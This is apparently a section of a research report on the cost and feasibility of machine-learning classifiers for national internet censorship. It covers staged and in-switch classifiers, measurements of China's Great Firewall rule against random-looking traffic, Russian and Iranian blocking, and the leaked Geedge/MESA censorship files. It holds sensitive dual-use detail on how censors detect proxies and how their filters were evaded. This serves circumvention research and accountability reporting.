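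### Cheaper models and staged filtering

A censor may not need accelerators. Liu and colleagues built a system that sorts traffic by application on an ordinary server with a 16-core processor. It classified 48,500 new flows per second, so four servers could handle the backbone link and 48 could handle the invented country at peak. At an assumed 10,000 dollars each, 48 servers would cost 480,000 dollars, an eighth of the price of the V100 cards.

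The system uses three models in sequence:

1. A decision tree judges each flow by its first packet.
2. If the tree is unsure, a more accurate model called LightGBM, which combines many small trees, judges the same packet.
3. If that model is also unsure, a second LightGBM model waits for the first ten packets.

About 24% of flows were classified using more than the first packet. The overall F1 score was 0.964, compared with 0.973 when the most accurate model classified every flow from ten packets, but the median classification time fell by a factor of 40.

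Staging reduced waiting time much more than it reduced computing. One copy of the staged system kept up with about 4,300 flows per second, 1.7 times the 2,500 handled by a system that sent every flow to the ten-packet model. Waiting time matters less than computing to a censor that is compiling a list of servers.

The choice of model made a bigger difference. On ten packets, the convolutional network took 7.3 milliseconds per flow, while LightGBM took 0.36 and was more accurate. Adding graphics processors did not help, because the system ran one prediction at a time and lost time moving data to them.

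These results come from about 23,500 recorded flows of 11 applications, which the researchers replayed at high speed with altered timestamps and addresses. Netflix and Zoom are also easier to recognise from a first packet than a proxy is. The first packet of a TCP connection normally comes from the user's operating system, not from the circumvention tool, so it would contain little information for the first stage to use, and a censor would probably have to let more flows reach the later stages.

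The older decision tree that Wails and colleagues rebuilt is a better guide to how well a model that needs little computing power can detect circumvention traffic. Its false positive rate of 6% is too high for blocking, but as a first filter it would send 98% of obfs4 flows on to the neural network and cut the network's workload to about a seventeenth. The hypothetical country would then need about 46 V100 cards instead of 770, plus ordinary servers to run the tree.

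Ignoring short flows could save even more. At Merit, only about one flow in 2,300 had the 100 data packets that the OpenVPN filter required. If the same were true of the invented country, 1,000 flows per second would remain at peak, which one V100 could classify. The equipment would still have to count packets in every flow, but counting takes much less computation than running a neural network.

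Sampling also cuts the cost. If the censor classifies one flow in ten, it needs a tenth of the cards, but a proxy must receive about 320 flows instead of 32 before the censor can judge it. A popular proxy would reach 320 quickly. For a private proxy with few users, the censor would do better to sample servers instead of flows, examining all traffic to a different tenth of the servers each day. It would then examine every server for one full day in ten, while still doing only a tenth of the work.

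### Classifiers inside network equipment

Another way to save money is to run part or all of the classifier on equipment that already forwards the traffic. Operators can program the main chip in some switches to do simple calculations on every packet at full speed. These chips can add, subtract and compare, but they cannot multiply and have little memory.

FlowLens, a system described by Barradas (2021) in *Unobservable Multimedia-based Covert Channels for Internet Censorship Circumvention*, works within these limits by shrinking the record of each flow. Counting a flow's packets at every length takes 1,500 counters, or 3,000 bytes. FlowLens groups lengths into steps of 16 bytes, which leaves 94 counters, then keeps only the ten that best separate the two kinds of traffic. This reduces the record to 20 bytes, so the switch can track 150 times as many flows in the same memory.

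The chip fills in these counters as packets pass. At the end of a collection period, the switch's general-purpose processor reads them and runs the classifier, which takes 100 to 200 microseconds per flow. The program used about 38.5% of the chip's main memory and very little of its other resources, so the switch could still do its ordinary work. Barradas estimates that for 250,000 simultaneous flows, a comparable system that sends packet lengths to a separate server would transfer 7.8 gigabytes every 30 seconds, while FlowLens would send about 4 megabytes of verdicts.

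The shortened record lowered accuracy on Facet, a tool that hides video in Skype calls, from 96% to 93%. Barradas measured this in a software simulation with equal numbers of genuine and disguised calls, where the classifier wrongly flagged about 7% of the genuine ones. At λ = 1,000, its precision would be 1.3%. FlowLens shows that a switch can collect the measurements a classifier needs, but blocking every call the classifier flags would mostly block legitimate calls.

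Memory is still a limit. If a switch tracks 250,000 flows and holds each for 30 seconds, it can take on about 8,300 new flows per second. At its busiest moments, the backbone link would need 18 such switches. When its memory is full, FlowLens by default ignores new flows until the period ends. A censor could shorten the period or track only flows to suspicious address ranges.

Later systems moved the model into the chip itself. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FENIX*, compared several of them on the 2016 VPN collection from New Brunswick, where the task was to sort VPN traffic into seven types of service. The score is the F1 averaged over the seven types:

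| System | Where the model runs | Type of model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Switch chip | Decision tree | 0.58 |
| NetBeacon | Switch chip | Random forest | 0.66 |
| N3IC | Smart network card | Simplified neural network | 0.74 |
| BoS | Switch chip | Simplified neural network | 0.86 |
| FlowLens | Switch's general processor | Boosted trees | 0.87 |
| FENIX | Separate chip beside the switch chip | Convolutional neural network | 0.89 |

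The scores only help to rank the designs, because the data is old and the task differs from a censor's. FlowLens's score is also less comparable, because it is for whole flows and the others are for single packets.

The designs differ more clearly in speed. N3IC handles at most 40 gigabits per second, and the fastest smart network cards on sale handle 400. A switch chip handles 4 to 12 terabits per second. FENIX combines the two approaches. Its switch chip records packet lengths and the gaps between packets, and sends some of these records to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can reconfigure. The FPGA runs the neural network in about 1.2 microseconds. Because the FPGA cannot keep up with the switch, a rate limiter selects which flows' records to send. A small decision tree on the switch chip classifies a flow's packets until the neural network's result arrives.

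Gao and colleagues tested this design on a custom board that they designed and built in about six months. In a simulation with tens of thousands of flows per second and terabits of traffic, the score fell by about 13% at the largest scale. Even at that scale, there were fewer flows per second than at the backbone link's peak.

*Flowrest*, a family of systems that run random forests in the switch, does better in some tests. *Programmable Data Planes for Network Security* (2025), a survey, gives accuracies of 87% to 95% for sorting encrypted traffic by application at full speed. A circumvention classifier with 95% accuracy and equal false-positive and false-negative rates would flag 5% of benign flows. That would make it useless for blocking, but it could serve as a first filter, reducing the neural network's work twentyfold at little extra cost where programmable switches are already in place.

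### One model for many sites

Training is a fixed cost, and copying a trained model costs almost nothing. The FlowLens classifier for disguised video calls takes up 24 kilobytes of storage, and its largest model takes 5.6 megabytes. A censor can therefore train in one place and send updates to hundreds of sites, as Geedge already does with its signatures.

A supplier can also spread the fixed cost over several customers. Suppose a classifier costs 10 million dollars to develop and the invented country needs another 4 million dollars' worth of cards. Alone, the country would pay 14 million, but if five countries of the same size bought from one supplier, each would pay 6 million. Buying is therefore much cheaper than developing for a small state, and it removes the need to find specialists at home.

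The saving is smaller if the model needs much adjustment for each country. Some of this adjustment could be automatic, as it was for the hidden-handshake detector, which learned from the provider's own traffic. The exceptions list would still need manual work in each country.

### Limits on speed and supply

Some specialists consider computing power an obstacle. *“密态网络安全前沿技术”专栏编者语* (2026), the introduction to a special issue of the Chinese journal *Acta Electronica Sinica* on encrypted networks, states that backbone links of 100 gigabits per second need a response within milliseconds. It adds that extracting measurements and running deep-learning models both take too long for the resources available. One of the issue's nine papers reviews circumvention tunnels and ways to analyse their traffic, so the remark comes from researchers close to the problem.

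The editors describe a defence that reacts to attacks as they happen. A censor that blocks in real time faces much the same difficulty, and a classifier in the traffic's path can do harm if it falls behind. Geedge's leaked files (covered in a later section) include a case of packet loss at a Xinjiang site that was blamed on a model. A censor that works on a copy of the traffic to compile a list of servers avoids most of this risk.

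The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China and Russia in 2022. This could make the newest cards expensive or hard to get, and the censor would compete for them with domestic AI companies. But the calculation for the invented country uses a card from 2017, and the staged system of Liu and colleagues ran on an ordinary processor. A shortage of advanced chips would therefore hinder a censor that runs a large neural network on every flow much more than one that filters first and uses simple models.

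FlowLens and FENIX both use Intel's Tofino programmable switch chips, which Intel has discontinued. Gao and colleagues argue that their design would work with other chips, such as Broadcom's Trident line, whose latest version can run neural networks on traffic. But they note that few of these chips let outsiders program that feature. A state that wanted classifiers in its switches would have to redesign the classifiers for new hardware or depend on what the manufacturers allow.

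## Observations of national censors from outside

A censor that could use a classifier does not necessarily do so. Researchers cannot inspect a national filter directly, but they can rent machines on both sides of it, send traffic between them, and compare what one sent with what the other received. By changing one property of the traffic at a time, they can often work out the rule the filter applies.

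### China's rule for random-looking traffic

On 6 November 2021, two days before a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee, people in China reported that their Shadowsocks and VMess servers had stopped working. Since 2019 the Great Firewall had probed suspected Shadowsocks servers before blocking them. Now it cut connections as they opened, and in more than 99% of the tests Wu and colleagues ran, it did so without sending a probe first.

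The researchers rented eleven servers in Beijing and four in San Francisco. The San Francisco servers accepted connections on every port and never sent any data back. A client in Beijing opened a connection, sent one packet of chosen bytes and disconnected. When a packet triggered the filter, the Firewall blocked that client from that server port for up to three minutes, so the researchers counted five failed follow-up connections in a row as a block. The Firewall reacted to only about 26.3% of the connections that matched its rule, so they sent each packet up to 25 times. At that rate, the chance that a matching packet gets through all 25 times is 0.737²⁵, or about one in 2,000.

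The researchers first sent 256 packets, each made of a different byte value repeated 100 times. The Firewall blocked 40 of them, all made of byte values with exactly four ones among their eight bits. Another 30 byte values also have four ones, but they are all printable characters, such as letters and digits. The researchers then alternated a byte that has seven ones with a byte that has a single one. Neither byte triggered the filter alone, but the mixture did, because it averages four ones per byte. Finally, they sent 401 packets in which the number of ones rose one at a time from 0 to 400, which gave the exact cut-offs.

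From many such tests, they inferred that the Firewall let a connection continue if its first data packet met any of five conditions:

1. It had an average of at most 3.4 or at least 4.6 one-bits per byte.
2. Its first six bytes were printable characters.
3. More than half of its bytes were printable.
4. It contained more than 20 printable bytes in a row.
5. Its first bytes matched the opening of TLS or HTTP.

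The Firewall could block everything else. Its rule therefore described ordinary traffic and treated whatever was left as suspect.

Counting ones takes less computation than measuring entropy and can substitute for it. Encrypted data has about four ones per byte, while the first TLS message from a 2022 version of Chrome averaged 1.56 because much of it was zeros. A packet of 200 random bytes meets one of the rule's five conditions for exemption only about 0.3% of the time, almost always because its first six bytes happen to be printable, which has a probability of (95/256)⁶. On long opening packets, the rule therefore has a true positive rate of about 99.7%, close to that of the neural network that Wails and colleagues trained to detect obfs4. The rule needs only one packet, while the network read up to 5,000.

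The rule was also easy to evade because the Firewall inspected only that packet. When the researchers sent one printable byte and then 200 random bytes one second later, all 25 connections went through.

### How a narrow target made the rule usable

Wu and colleagues measured the 0.6% error rate given earlier at the University of Colorado Boulder, by applying the rule to a copy of the traffic without blocking anything. Between July and September 2022, the rule matched 9.7 million of 1.7 billion connections. Few of these were likely to be proxy connections, because those would have begun with random bytes, and many of the matches began with the same six bytes as thousands of others. The most common six-byte opening accounted for 5% of matches, and exempting the ten most common would have removed about an eighth of the errors.

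To find out where the Firewall applied the rule, the researchers scanned a tenth of the internet's addresses for web servers in May 2022 and sent random data from Beijing to those that answered. The rule affected 2% of these, concentrated in a few networks. Within a network, the Firewall usually applied the rule to a whole block of addresses or to none of it. The affected networks all belonged to companies that rent out servers, including Constant, Alibaba's American network and parts of DigitalOcean, Linode and Amazon. Akamai and Cloudflare, which mainly deliver other companies' websites, were largely unaffected.

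The effect of these limits is easiest to see in the invented country with 100 million users and 100 billion benign flows a day. The table assumes, as before, that rented servers receive 2% of benign flows and 80% of circumventing ones, and that one flow in a thousand is fully encrypted circumvention traffic:

| Traffic the rule covers | Wrong blocks a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 600 million | 14% |
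| Only flows to rented servers | 12 million | 87% |
| Only flows to rented servers, blocking 26.3% of matches | 3.2 million | 87% |

Applying the rule only to selected networks reduces wrong blocks from six per user per day to about one per user per month. The number of failures would be higher, because each block also cuts the user off from that server port for a few minutes. The error rate on rented servers may also differ from the rate in Colorado. Even so, choosing the networks carefully makes a crude rule tolerable, and it did more for precision than a better classifier would have done.

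The reconstruction held up well in a further test. The researchers took the 442,928 different six-byte openings among the matching Colorado connections, added random data to each and sent them through the real Firewall. Only one got through, and it revealed an exemption they had missed. The test could not have found exemptions that depend on later bytes, because those bytes were random.

Several details suggest that engineers wrote the rule. The cut-offs of 3.4 and 4.6 are equally far from four, and the others are round numbers such as half and 20. The rules also had not changed when the researchers repeated their tests in February 2023, although developers of several popular tools had been exploiting the exemptions since January 2022. A system that learned regularly from new traffic would probably have adapted. But engineers could also have taken cut-offs from a trained model and rounded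 them, much as Xue and colleagues did for their OpenVPN filter.

The blocking stopped on 15 March 2023, two days after the end of the parliamentary session that re-elected Xi Jinping as president, according to slides by Wu and colleagues. The censor may have tolerated mistaken blocks only during a politically sensitive period, but the start and end dates alone are weak evidence for this. The slides also date the first blocking of TLS-based tools to October 2022, shortly before a party congress. The study of fully encrypted traffic does not explain how the blocking of TLS-based tools worked.

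### How many people get through in China

Estimates of the share of internet users who circumvent the Firewall have ranged from 3% to 30%, and this share affects how rare the censor's target is. *Behind the Great Firewall* (Batke and Edelson, 2026; co-published by the magazine ChinaFile in June) narrows the range with weekly reports from the Geedge leak. The reports cover traffic that crossed Xinjiang's border on two of the region's three main providers between January and July 2023.

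On average, just over 4% of that traffic went to or came from abroad, which the researchers treat as the most that VPNs could have carried. To estimate the minimum number of users, they started with Google, the foreign service that the most addresses contacted, at about 48,000 addresses a day. Doubling this to allow for the missing provider and rounding up gives 100,000 people, or 0.4% of the population. They conclude that the true share is a low single-digit percentage, and that this would probably hold in the rest of China even if VPN use were two or three times as common there.

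Neither bound is firm. The average address exchanged only 1.7 megabytes a day with Google and, according to the study, most of these connections probably failed, so the lower bound includes people who did not get through. It also leaves out users of unapproved VPNs, whose destinations were hidden from Geedge's equipment. The upper bound applies to the share of traffic, and the share of people using VPNs could be larger if they use them sparingly. Xinjiang is also the most heavily policed region in China, and HRIC (2026), a human rights organisation, notes that the low figures could reflect fear as much as successful blocking.

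The design of the underground proxy services known as airports weakens the upper bound further. Habib and colleagues found 3,431 active airports and subscribed to 35 of them. A typical airport has entry servers inside China and exit servers abroad, reportedly connected by leased private lines that avoid the congested public links. A Xinjiang user's connection to an entry server in another province would appear in Geedge's reports as domestic traffic.

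This design also limits what a classifier at the border can achieve. The user's connection to the proxy never crosses the border, and the leased line may bypass the equipment that inspects public traffic. A censor would have to look for the entry servers inside domestic networks or pursue the businesses. Airports take payment through Alipay and WeChat Pay, and the authorities often shut them down, which requires no traffic analysis.

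If 0.4% to 3% of people use circumvention tools and send a tenth of their flows through them, there are about 330 to 2,500 benign flows for every circumvention flow. The tenth is an assumption, and the ratio would be much higher for a classifier that recognises only one kind of tool.

The number of users can also fall for reasons largely unrelated to detection. Lantern had more than four million monthly users in China at the start of 2023 and fewer than half a million by early 2025, according to Mysterium VPN, which sells VPN access. A campaign against cross-border access in April 2026 reportedly involved several government departments as well as tighter technical restrictions, according to Chinascope's *Documents on China's Crackdown on Cross-Border Internet Access and VPN Use*. A drop in users after such a campaign would be weak evidence of how well the Firewall recognises proxies.

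### Russia's size limit and its action against VLESS

One widely reported Russian restriction makes little attempt to recognise proxies. Since 9 June 2025, Russian networks have cut off connections to sites behind Cloudflare after about 16 kilobytes, too little to load most web pages. *Russian Internet users are unable to access the open Internet* (Tremante and Starzak) describes the effect as seen from Cloudflare's servers and cites outside reports of similar disruption at the hosting companies Hetzner, DigitalOcean and OVH. According to a summary by Lantern, a connection is cut off when it uses TLS over TCP, the server is in a foreign data centre, and the server has sent more than 15 to 20 kilobytes. Cloudflare also saw the limit on QUIC connections, so the summary may describe only part of the system. Antipov (2026), in *Первые 16 КБ ваши. Дальше российский интернет перестаёт отвечать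 за зарубежные серверы* on the Russian security site SecurityLab, reports that a check of 435 points in November 2026 found signs that the limit on foreign hosting was still in place.

China and Russia both concentrated on networks that rent out servers. China then tested each connection, while Russia imposed a limit that stops nearly any page of normal size, so almost every ordinary visit to a site on the affected networks is a false positive. A censor that accepts this much overblocking has little use for a precise classifier.

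VLESS is harder to identify because it usually runs inside TLS and has no readable opening of its own. *Roskomnadzor restricted access to 439 VPN services in Russia* (www1.ru, 2026) reports that the agency had restricted 439 VPN services by January 2026, 70% more than in October, and had been blocking VLESS, SOCKS5 and L2TP more actively since December. According to Mediazona's *Behind the curtain. A comprehensive guide to Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026), most VPN providers responded by sending their users new configurations, so the reality is "more nuanced" than some reports of a complete block on VLESS.

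A new configuration typically changes the server's address, the site name it shows or the way the client opens the connection, but leaves the handshake hidden inside the proxy traffic largely unchanged. If new settings were enough to restore service, the filter was probably matching one of the details that changed. No one has published a controlled test of which detail it was, and in May the Carnegie Endowment (2026) still wrote that Roskomnadzor had no way of dealing with protocols like VLESS.

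Some Russian specialists suspect that the filter uses a behavioural rule. One wrote on Habr, a technology site, that browsers also failed when they opened many connections to Selectel, a hosting company, even though the servers were inside Russia. The writer concluded that the filter reacts to a burst of packets on TLS 1.3 connections and does not use a blacklist. This is a reasonable guess from a few observations, and such a rule could be written in two lines of code, without machine learning. Re: Russia, an analysis site, repeats a claim from another Habr channel that the filters have in effect been running in a "self-learning mode", but gives no measurement to support it.

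The Russian blocking rules that researchers have isolated are simple. One targets Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), the successor to the encrypted site names that China blocked in 2020. According to Lantern's summary of a 2025 study, TSPU devices drop an opening message if it contains both the ECH extension and the name "cloudflare-ech.com", which Cloudflare puts in all its ECH settings. Connections to servers outside Cloudflare's address ranges go through, so the filter only has to match an exact name at known addresses, which requires no statistics.

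### Faster blocking in autumn 2026

Ten VPN services reported tighter restrictions within a week of the September 2026 parliamentary elections, according to Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026). One had to replace eight servers in five days, and two said Roskomnadzor had blocked the addresses of all their servers. This could result from a traffic classifier or from an official buying a subscription and copying the list of servers. The head of the VPN Guild, an industry group, said the blocking had gradually intensified since early August.

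In November the blocking became much faster. *Одна минута на 19 IP-адресов. Администраторы VPN рассказали, как ускорились блокировки* (Antipov, 2026) describes an analysis of about 1.3 million messages that server administrators exchanged over 15 months. On 5 November one administrator lost 19 addresses in a minute, and some new addresses stopped working after about three minutes. Another administrator's first server had lasted more than a year, the next two about 40 days each, and the fourth four days. Many servers became reachable again on 7 November, but the restrictions returned a day later.

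Roskomnadzor's announced machine-learning filter was reported finished the same month, but Antipov notes that no direct evidence links it to the faster blocking. A server-level classifier could act in three minutes, since one person's browsing can produce the 32 flows it needs in that time. Probing could be as fast, and blocking a hosting company's whole address range would stop a new server before anyone had used it.

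The messages are also a poor measure of blocking. They come from one professional community, and the analysis sorted them with text patterns and a language model, with an estimated error of 10–20% that nobody has checked. A cooling failure in a foreign data centre apparently caused the largest cluster of complaints, on 15 August. The analysis included no independent network measurements.

In late November, tests by a project called Red Atlas found broken connections to foreign servers in one part of the mobile network of MTS, a large Russian operator, but not in another part of the same network or at a second operator, MegaFon. The affected addresses included Akamai servers that deliver content for Apple and Microsoft, which is some evidence that the filter uses a rule about addresses or volume. Sixteen kilobytes take 10 to 14 packets, so either the number of bytes or the number of packets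 could trigger the filter. Antipov reported on 28 November that researchers were still trying to find out which.

In a talk at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, a VPN provider described two levels of blocking. Some servers lost all traffic from Russia, while others received traffic only on port 443, the standard port for HTTPS, including the first packet of the TLS handshake. The provider took the partial blocks to mean that the censor was unsure. This explanation would fit a classifier that produces a score, with a higher threshold for full blocks than for partial ones. It would also fit two address lists, one compiled from weaker evidence and the other from stronger evidence.

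### Iran's list of permitted protocols

Iran has at times avoided the classification problem by allowing only a few protocols. *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (2025) reports tests in which DNS, HTTP and HTTPS connections to foreign servers generally worked on their usual ports. Everything else the researchers tried, including OpenVPN and unlabelled traffic on other ports, got no response. The filter also reset TLS connections to forbidden sites such as Instagram after reading the site's name. This pattern matches the filter Iran used in 2020.

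Such a filter blocks every fully encrypted tool without having to recognise any of them, but it also blocks any legitimate service it does not specifically allow. It still lets through proxies that run inside TLS on port 443, which are the tools a statistical classifier would be most useful for detecting. The Iranian tests found this filter but no sign of a classifier behind it.

### What probing cannot settle

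As of early December 2026, no outside measurement is known to have shown a learned model blocking live traffic in any country. This absence is weaker evidence against the use of such models than it may seem, because outside measurement works best on simple rules. Wu and colleagues could reconstruct China's rule because it depended on one packet, took effect within seconds and unblocked the server port after a few minutes.

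A classifier like the one tested at Merit would be much harder to map, because it might depend on the size, direction and timing of 25 packets at once. If a tester tried ten packet sizes at each of the 25 positions, changing one position at a time would take 250 variants, but testing every combination would take 10²⁵. If a flagged server stays blocked for months, as Russian administrators report, the tester would also need a new address after each variant that triggers a block. A classifier that judges servers rather than single flows would need dozens of similar flows before it reacted.

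Researchers could still separate some of the explanations by renting many new servers in one network, sending ordinary proxy traffic to half of them, and sending the same data with altered packet sizes to the rest. If only the first group were blocked, packet sizes, rather than an address list, would explain the blocking. Only internal evidence, such as source code or documents, could show whether an engineer wrote the packet-size rule by hand or took it from a trained model.

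A model that only chooses which servers to probe would be even harder to detect. The Great Firewall waits an arbitrary time after seeing a suspicious connection before it sends a probe, so a tester cannot easily tell which connection caused the probe. Wu and colleagues could study this step only after they had learned a set of rules to try from testing the real-time filter. They found that the probing system used the same five exemptions plus a condition on packet length. They also sent again 45 packets that had triggered probes in an earlier study and now met one of the exemptions, and the Firewall let all 45 through. The selection rule had therefore probably changed since 2020, but the tests could not show whether an engineer or a model had changed it.

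## Leaked documents and source code from a censorship supplier

On 11 September 2025, about 600 gigabytes of internal files leaked from Geedge Networks, which makes the Tiangou Secure Gateway (TSG), and from the MESA Lab, a research team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The files could show how a censor's rules are made. Ablove and colleagues describe the leak as the first of source code from a commercial deep packet inspection (DPI) product.

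### What leaked and who has read it

MESA formed in 2012, and its packet-processing platform, SAPP, went into large-scale use in 2014. Geedge was founded in 2018. According to Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak*, Geedge's chief scientist is Fang Binxing, known as the father of the Great Firewall, and much of its staff, including the chief technology officer, came from MESA. SAPP became a core part of TSG.

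About 500 gigabytes of the leak is an archive of the server that stores Geedge's installable software. The rest, in compressed form, is 64 gigabytes of MESA's source code, 50 gigabytes of documents from both organisations, and under 3 gigabytes of tickets in which engineers recorded faults and customers' complaints.

InterSecLab, a research group, spent nine months indexing and translating the documents before they became public, then published a 76-page report, *The Internet Coup*. Amnesty International, Justice for Myanmar and several newspapers covered the exports. For *Geedge Cases* (2026), Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues extracted 6.9 million domain names from the files and checked from five locations which were censored. About 94% of the censored names were missing from the two lists that censorship researchers normally test, so measurements based on those lists miss most of this blocking.

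Most public information about detection methods in the files comes from an index by Lantern. To build it, language-model agents read the text in batches and extract one finding at a time, each with a confidence grade. Lantern warns that a single support ticket or a line in a code history is not a verified fact. The index also mixes product documents with student projects, so it matters how far each project got.

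The files seem to end in late 2024. A log of changes to VPN signatures stops in November 2024, and InterSecLab must have begun its nine months of work at about that time. Cimpanu (2026) writes in *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* that the code's history goes back to November 2024, but the repositories contain work from 2019 and 2020, so the history more likely ends in November 2024.

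### Where the firewall runs

Kazakhstan became Geedge's first client in 2018. Ethiopia, Myanmar, Pakistan and at least one unidentified country also bought the system, and inside China the company worked for Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian. In Pakistan, TSG replaced equipment made by Sandvine, which left in 2023 under American sanctions. According to Lantern's *Ethiopia*, a page that collects findings from published research, Geedge apparently reused Sandvine's hardware.

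The Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* describes an interface in which a customer's local staff choose which VPNs and circumvention tools to block or allow, while Geedge updates the inspection engine remotely from China. The company also keeps one database of VPN, proxy and bridge servers from all its deployments, so a server it finds in one country can be added to another country's blocklist.

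Geedge also reused methods across customers. It developed a way to block Psiphon, a widely used circumvention tool, for Myanmar and then tested it for Ethiopia. At a meeting in Urumqi in July 2024, staff planned to pass features developed for Xinjiang on to foreign clients. According to Lantern, OONI, a project that measures blocking from volunteers' devices, found access to Psiphon in Myanmar "highly limited" from June 2024 to March 2025. OONI's data cannot separate the effect of Geedge's equipment from that of other measures in Myanmar.

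### How TSG recognises a tool

From their working copy of TSG, Ablove and colleagues learned which protocols it can parse and how its blocking rules are structured. A signature can test the client's TLS fingerprint (JA3 or JA4, a short code computed from the options in the ClientHello), the issuer of the server's certificate, the site name, the server's address, the length of a packet and the bytes in the first one. Many signatures require several of these at once. The first three examples below are from Lantern, and the fourth is from Lantern's *Fully-encrypted protocol detection*:

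| Service | What the signature matches |
|---|---|
| CyberGhost (WireGuard) | UDP traffic to port 1337 with a fixed four-byte pattern |
| Windscribe (OpenVPN) | Two byte patterns at fixed positions and a payload of exactly 86 bytes |
| ExpressVPN | A known JA3 code, or a known site name, or one of more than 700 server addresses |
| Ivacy VPN | A first packet of exactly 42 bytes with a fixed six-byte pattern |

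Such rules rarely match by accident. If Ivacy's six bytes must appear at the start of the packet, a packet of random data has a 1 in 2⁴⁸ chance of matching, or about 1 in 280 trillion. Even if all 100 billion of the invented country's daily flows began with random bytes, one would match by chance about once in eight years. A false positive is therefore likely only if another program uses the same opening bytes.

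In a memo for a project in Xinjiang, Lantern found a largely manual procedure for writing signatures, in which engineers download an app, record its traffic and pick out the fields that identify it. They also have to update the signatures as apps change. When the Ethiopian customer tested Ultrasurf, a tool that changes its server addresses often, TSG blocked it only after a signature update, according to Lantern. Geedge had marked nine commercial VPNs as "resolved". Its signature log for March to November 2024 covers 29 VPNs and circumvention tools, 21 of them at the highest risk level.

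Lantern reports that a new version of the signature database at one site in Xinjiang raised the share of traffic that TSG could identify from 23% to 68% within days. About a third of the traffic was still unidentified, and it could have included traffic from circumvention tools.

Other tests in the files use statistics but no training. MESA packaged a standard set of randomness tests and tried it on voice calls from the Chinese app WeChat and on Telegram traffic. One plugin compares the sequence of packet lengths in a flow with stored patterns. A database query, which someone who had studied a circumvention tool's traffic could write by hand, searches traffic for which TSG cannot identify the application. It looks for clients that contact at least 30 servers on high-numbered ports within five seconds and exchange only a few packets with each.

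TSG's signature system extends detectors from nDPI, an open-source project, and TSG also includes an inspection engine that Geedge licensed from another company. Lantern reports that this engine crashed repeatedly on certain kinds of packet in Ethiopia between October and December 2023. Ablove and colleagues, quoted by Cimpanu, found code copied from several third parties and described a signature-database update that made SAPP restart. On equipment like this, any new component, including a machine-learning classifier, can interrupt the filtering of other traffic.

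### What links it to the Great Firewall

Ablove and colleagues found features in TSG's code that an outsider can recognise in network traffic, including custom random number generators and oddities in how it parses messages. A device that forges packets has to fill some fields with arbitrary numbers, so an unusual generator can leave a pattern in those fields. The researchers used these features to identify TSG, or something closely related, in the Great Firewall.

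The match covers only part of the Firewall. Cimpanu's article calls TSG one of the Firewall's three known filtering capabilities, but it also reproduces a comment from Bill Marczak that makes a narrower claim. Marczak says researchers have described three DNS injectors in the Firewall (machines that send false answers to DNS requests), and only one of them behaved like Geedge's code.

No entry in Lantern's index ties China's 2021 rule against random-looking traffic to MESA or Geedge. The rule does have something in common with the kind of randomness tests MESA used. The simplest test in the standard set checks whether ones and zeros are about equally common, which the rule also measured. But that idea is old and public, so the similarity is weak evidence of a link.

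### Wrong blocks in Ethiopia

Psiphon gave Geedge's engineers more trouble than the commercial VPNs because it had no obvious signature, so they collected the addresses it used. Lantern reports that in an early MESA test, using a list of more than 10,000 Psiphon servers delayed a client's connection by at least three minutes but did not stop it. It also reports that a later list at one deployment reached about 70,000 addresses. A service added new addresses to TSG's rules on a schedule. The developers called this step "learning", but Lantern's entry on the service describes only collecting and transferring addresses, and does not mention a trained model.

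Blocking by address list also blocks anything else that uses the same addresses. A ticket from the Ethiopian deployment records customers' complaints that the rule against VPNs had blocked other applications too. Geedge wrote an analysis titled "The collateral damage analysis of Psiphon3 Blocking" and used an exemption list that lets a connection through if the site name it displays belongs to a popular domain. A circumvention tool that displayed one of those names could presumably pass as well, so the exemption reduced wrong blocks but would miss some circumvention traffic.

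TSG also misidentified traffic that it was not blocking. In 2022, engineers told the Ethiopian customer that the system over-counted Psiphon and Freegate, another circumvention tool. Psiphon had appeared among the top two applications in the country's traffic statistics, but the engineers wrote that Ethiopia had no blocks in place and that Psiphon's real share was not that high, according to Lantern. A probable cause is that TSG looked for both tools partly by matching site names against a list of the most common ones, so ordinary visits to those sites would also match.

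The base-rate problem thus affects handwritten rules as well as learned ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Psiphon carries 0.1% of a country's traffic and a rule mislabels 5% of everything else as Psiphon. The statistics would show Psiphon at about 5% of traffic, but 98% of the traffic labeled Psiphon would be something else.

The name matching also overloaded the processors in Ethiopia, which triggered a safety feature that let connections through uninspected. Lantern reports that engineers restructured the signatures, which raised capacity from 33,000 to 73,000 new connections per second, and switched the safety feature off. Since name matching could overload these processors, they would have had little capacity left to run a neural network.

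According to Lantern, about half of the sampled YouTube and Facebook sessions in Ethiopia at one point bypassed TSG's processing equipment because of the way the network split traffic. A random split would weaken the blocking only slightly, as with China's random sampling, but if the split depended on the route a user's traffic takes, some users would always escape blocking, however good the classifier.

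### Learned models in the laboratory

MESA's researchers worked on learned classifiers throughout the period that the files cover. The table sorts the main projects in Lantern's index by how far they got:

| Date | Target | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Encrypted audio and video | Trial in TSG's test environment |
| Late 2021 | Encrypted video | First version planned for live networks |
| 2022 | Encrypted DNS | Research (master's thesis) |
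| 2023 | Psiphon and three commercial VPNs | Research |
| Not given | VPN, proxy and Tor servers in Pakistan | Research |
| Not given | Traffic that manipulates packets to confuse a filter | Research |
| Not given | Encrypted voice calls | Live traffic at a test site in Xinjiang |

The 2023 project comes closest to a classifier for circumvention traffic. A researcher recorded traffic from Psiphon, Surfshark, TorGuard and Hotspot Shield, computed statistics for each flow with a public tool, and tested a classifier that appears to give each flow the label of the examples it most resembles. Lantern's entry gives no error rates. Each recording came from a single product under known conditions, so even good scores would have the same weaknesses as the laboratory tests described earlier.

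MESA's researchers knew about some of those weaknesses. One of them trained a classifier for encrypted DNS on the public VPN collection from New Brunswick and on new recordings. Lantern found separate tests of this classifier with and without kinds of traffic missing from the training data. The model in the 2022 thesis, which Fang Binxing supervised, was trained only on examples of encrypted DNS and treated anything similar enough as a match, so it needed no collection of ordinary traffic. Lantern's *Website fingerprinting* explains that the model was meant to catch what the fixed rules had missed.

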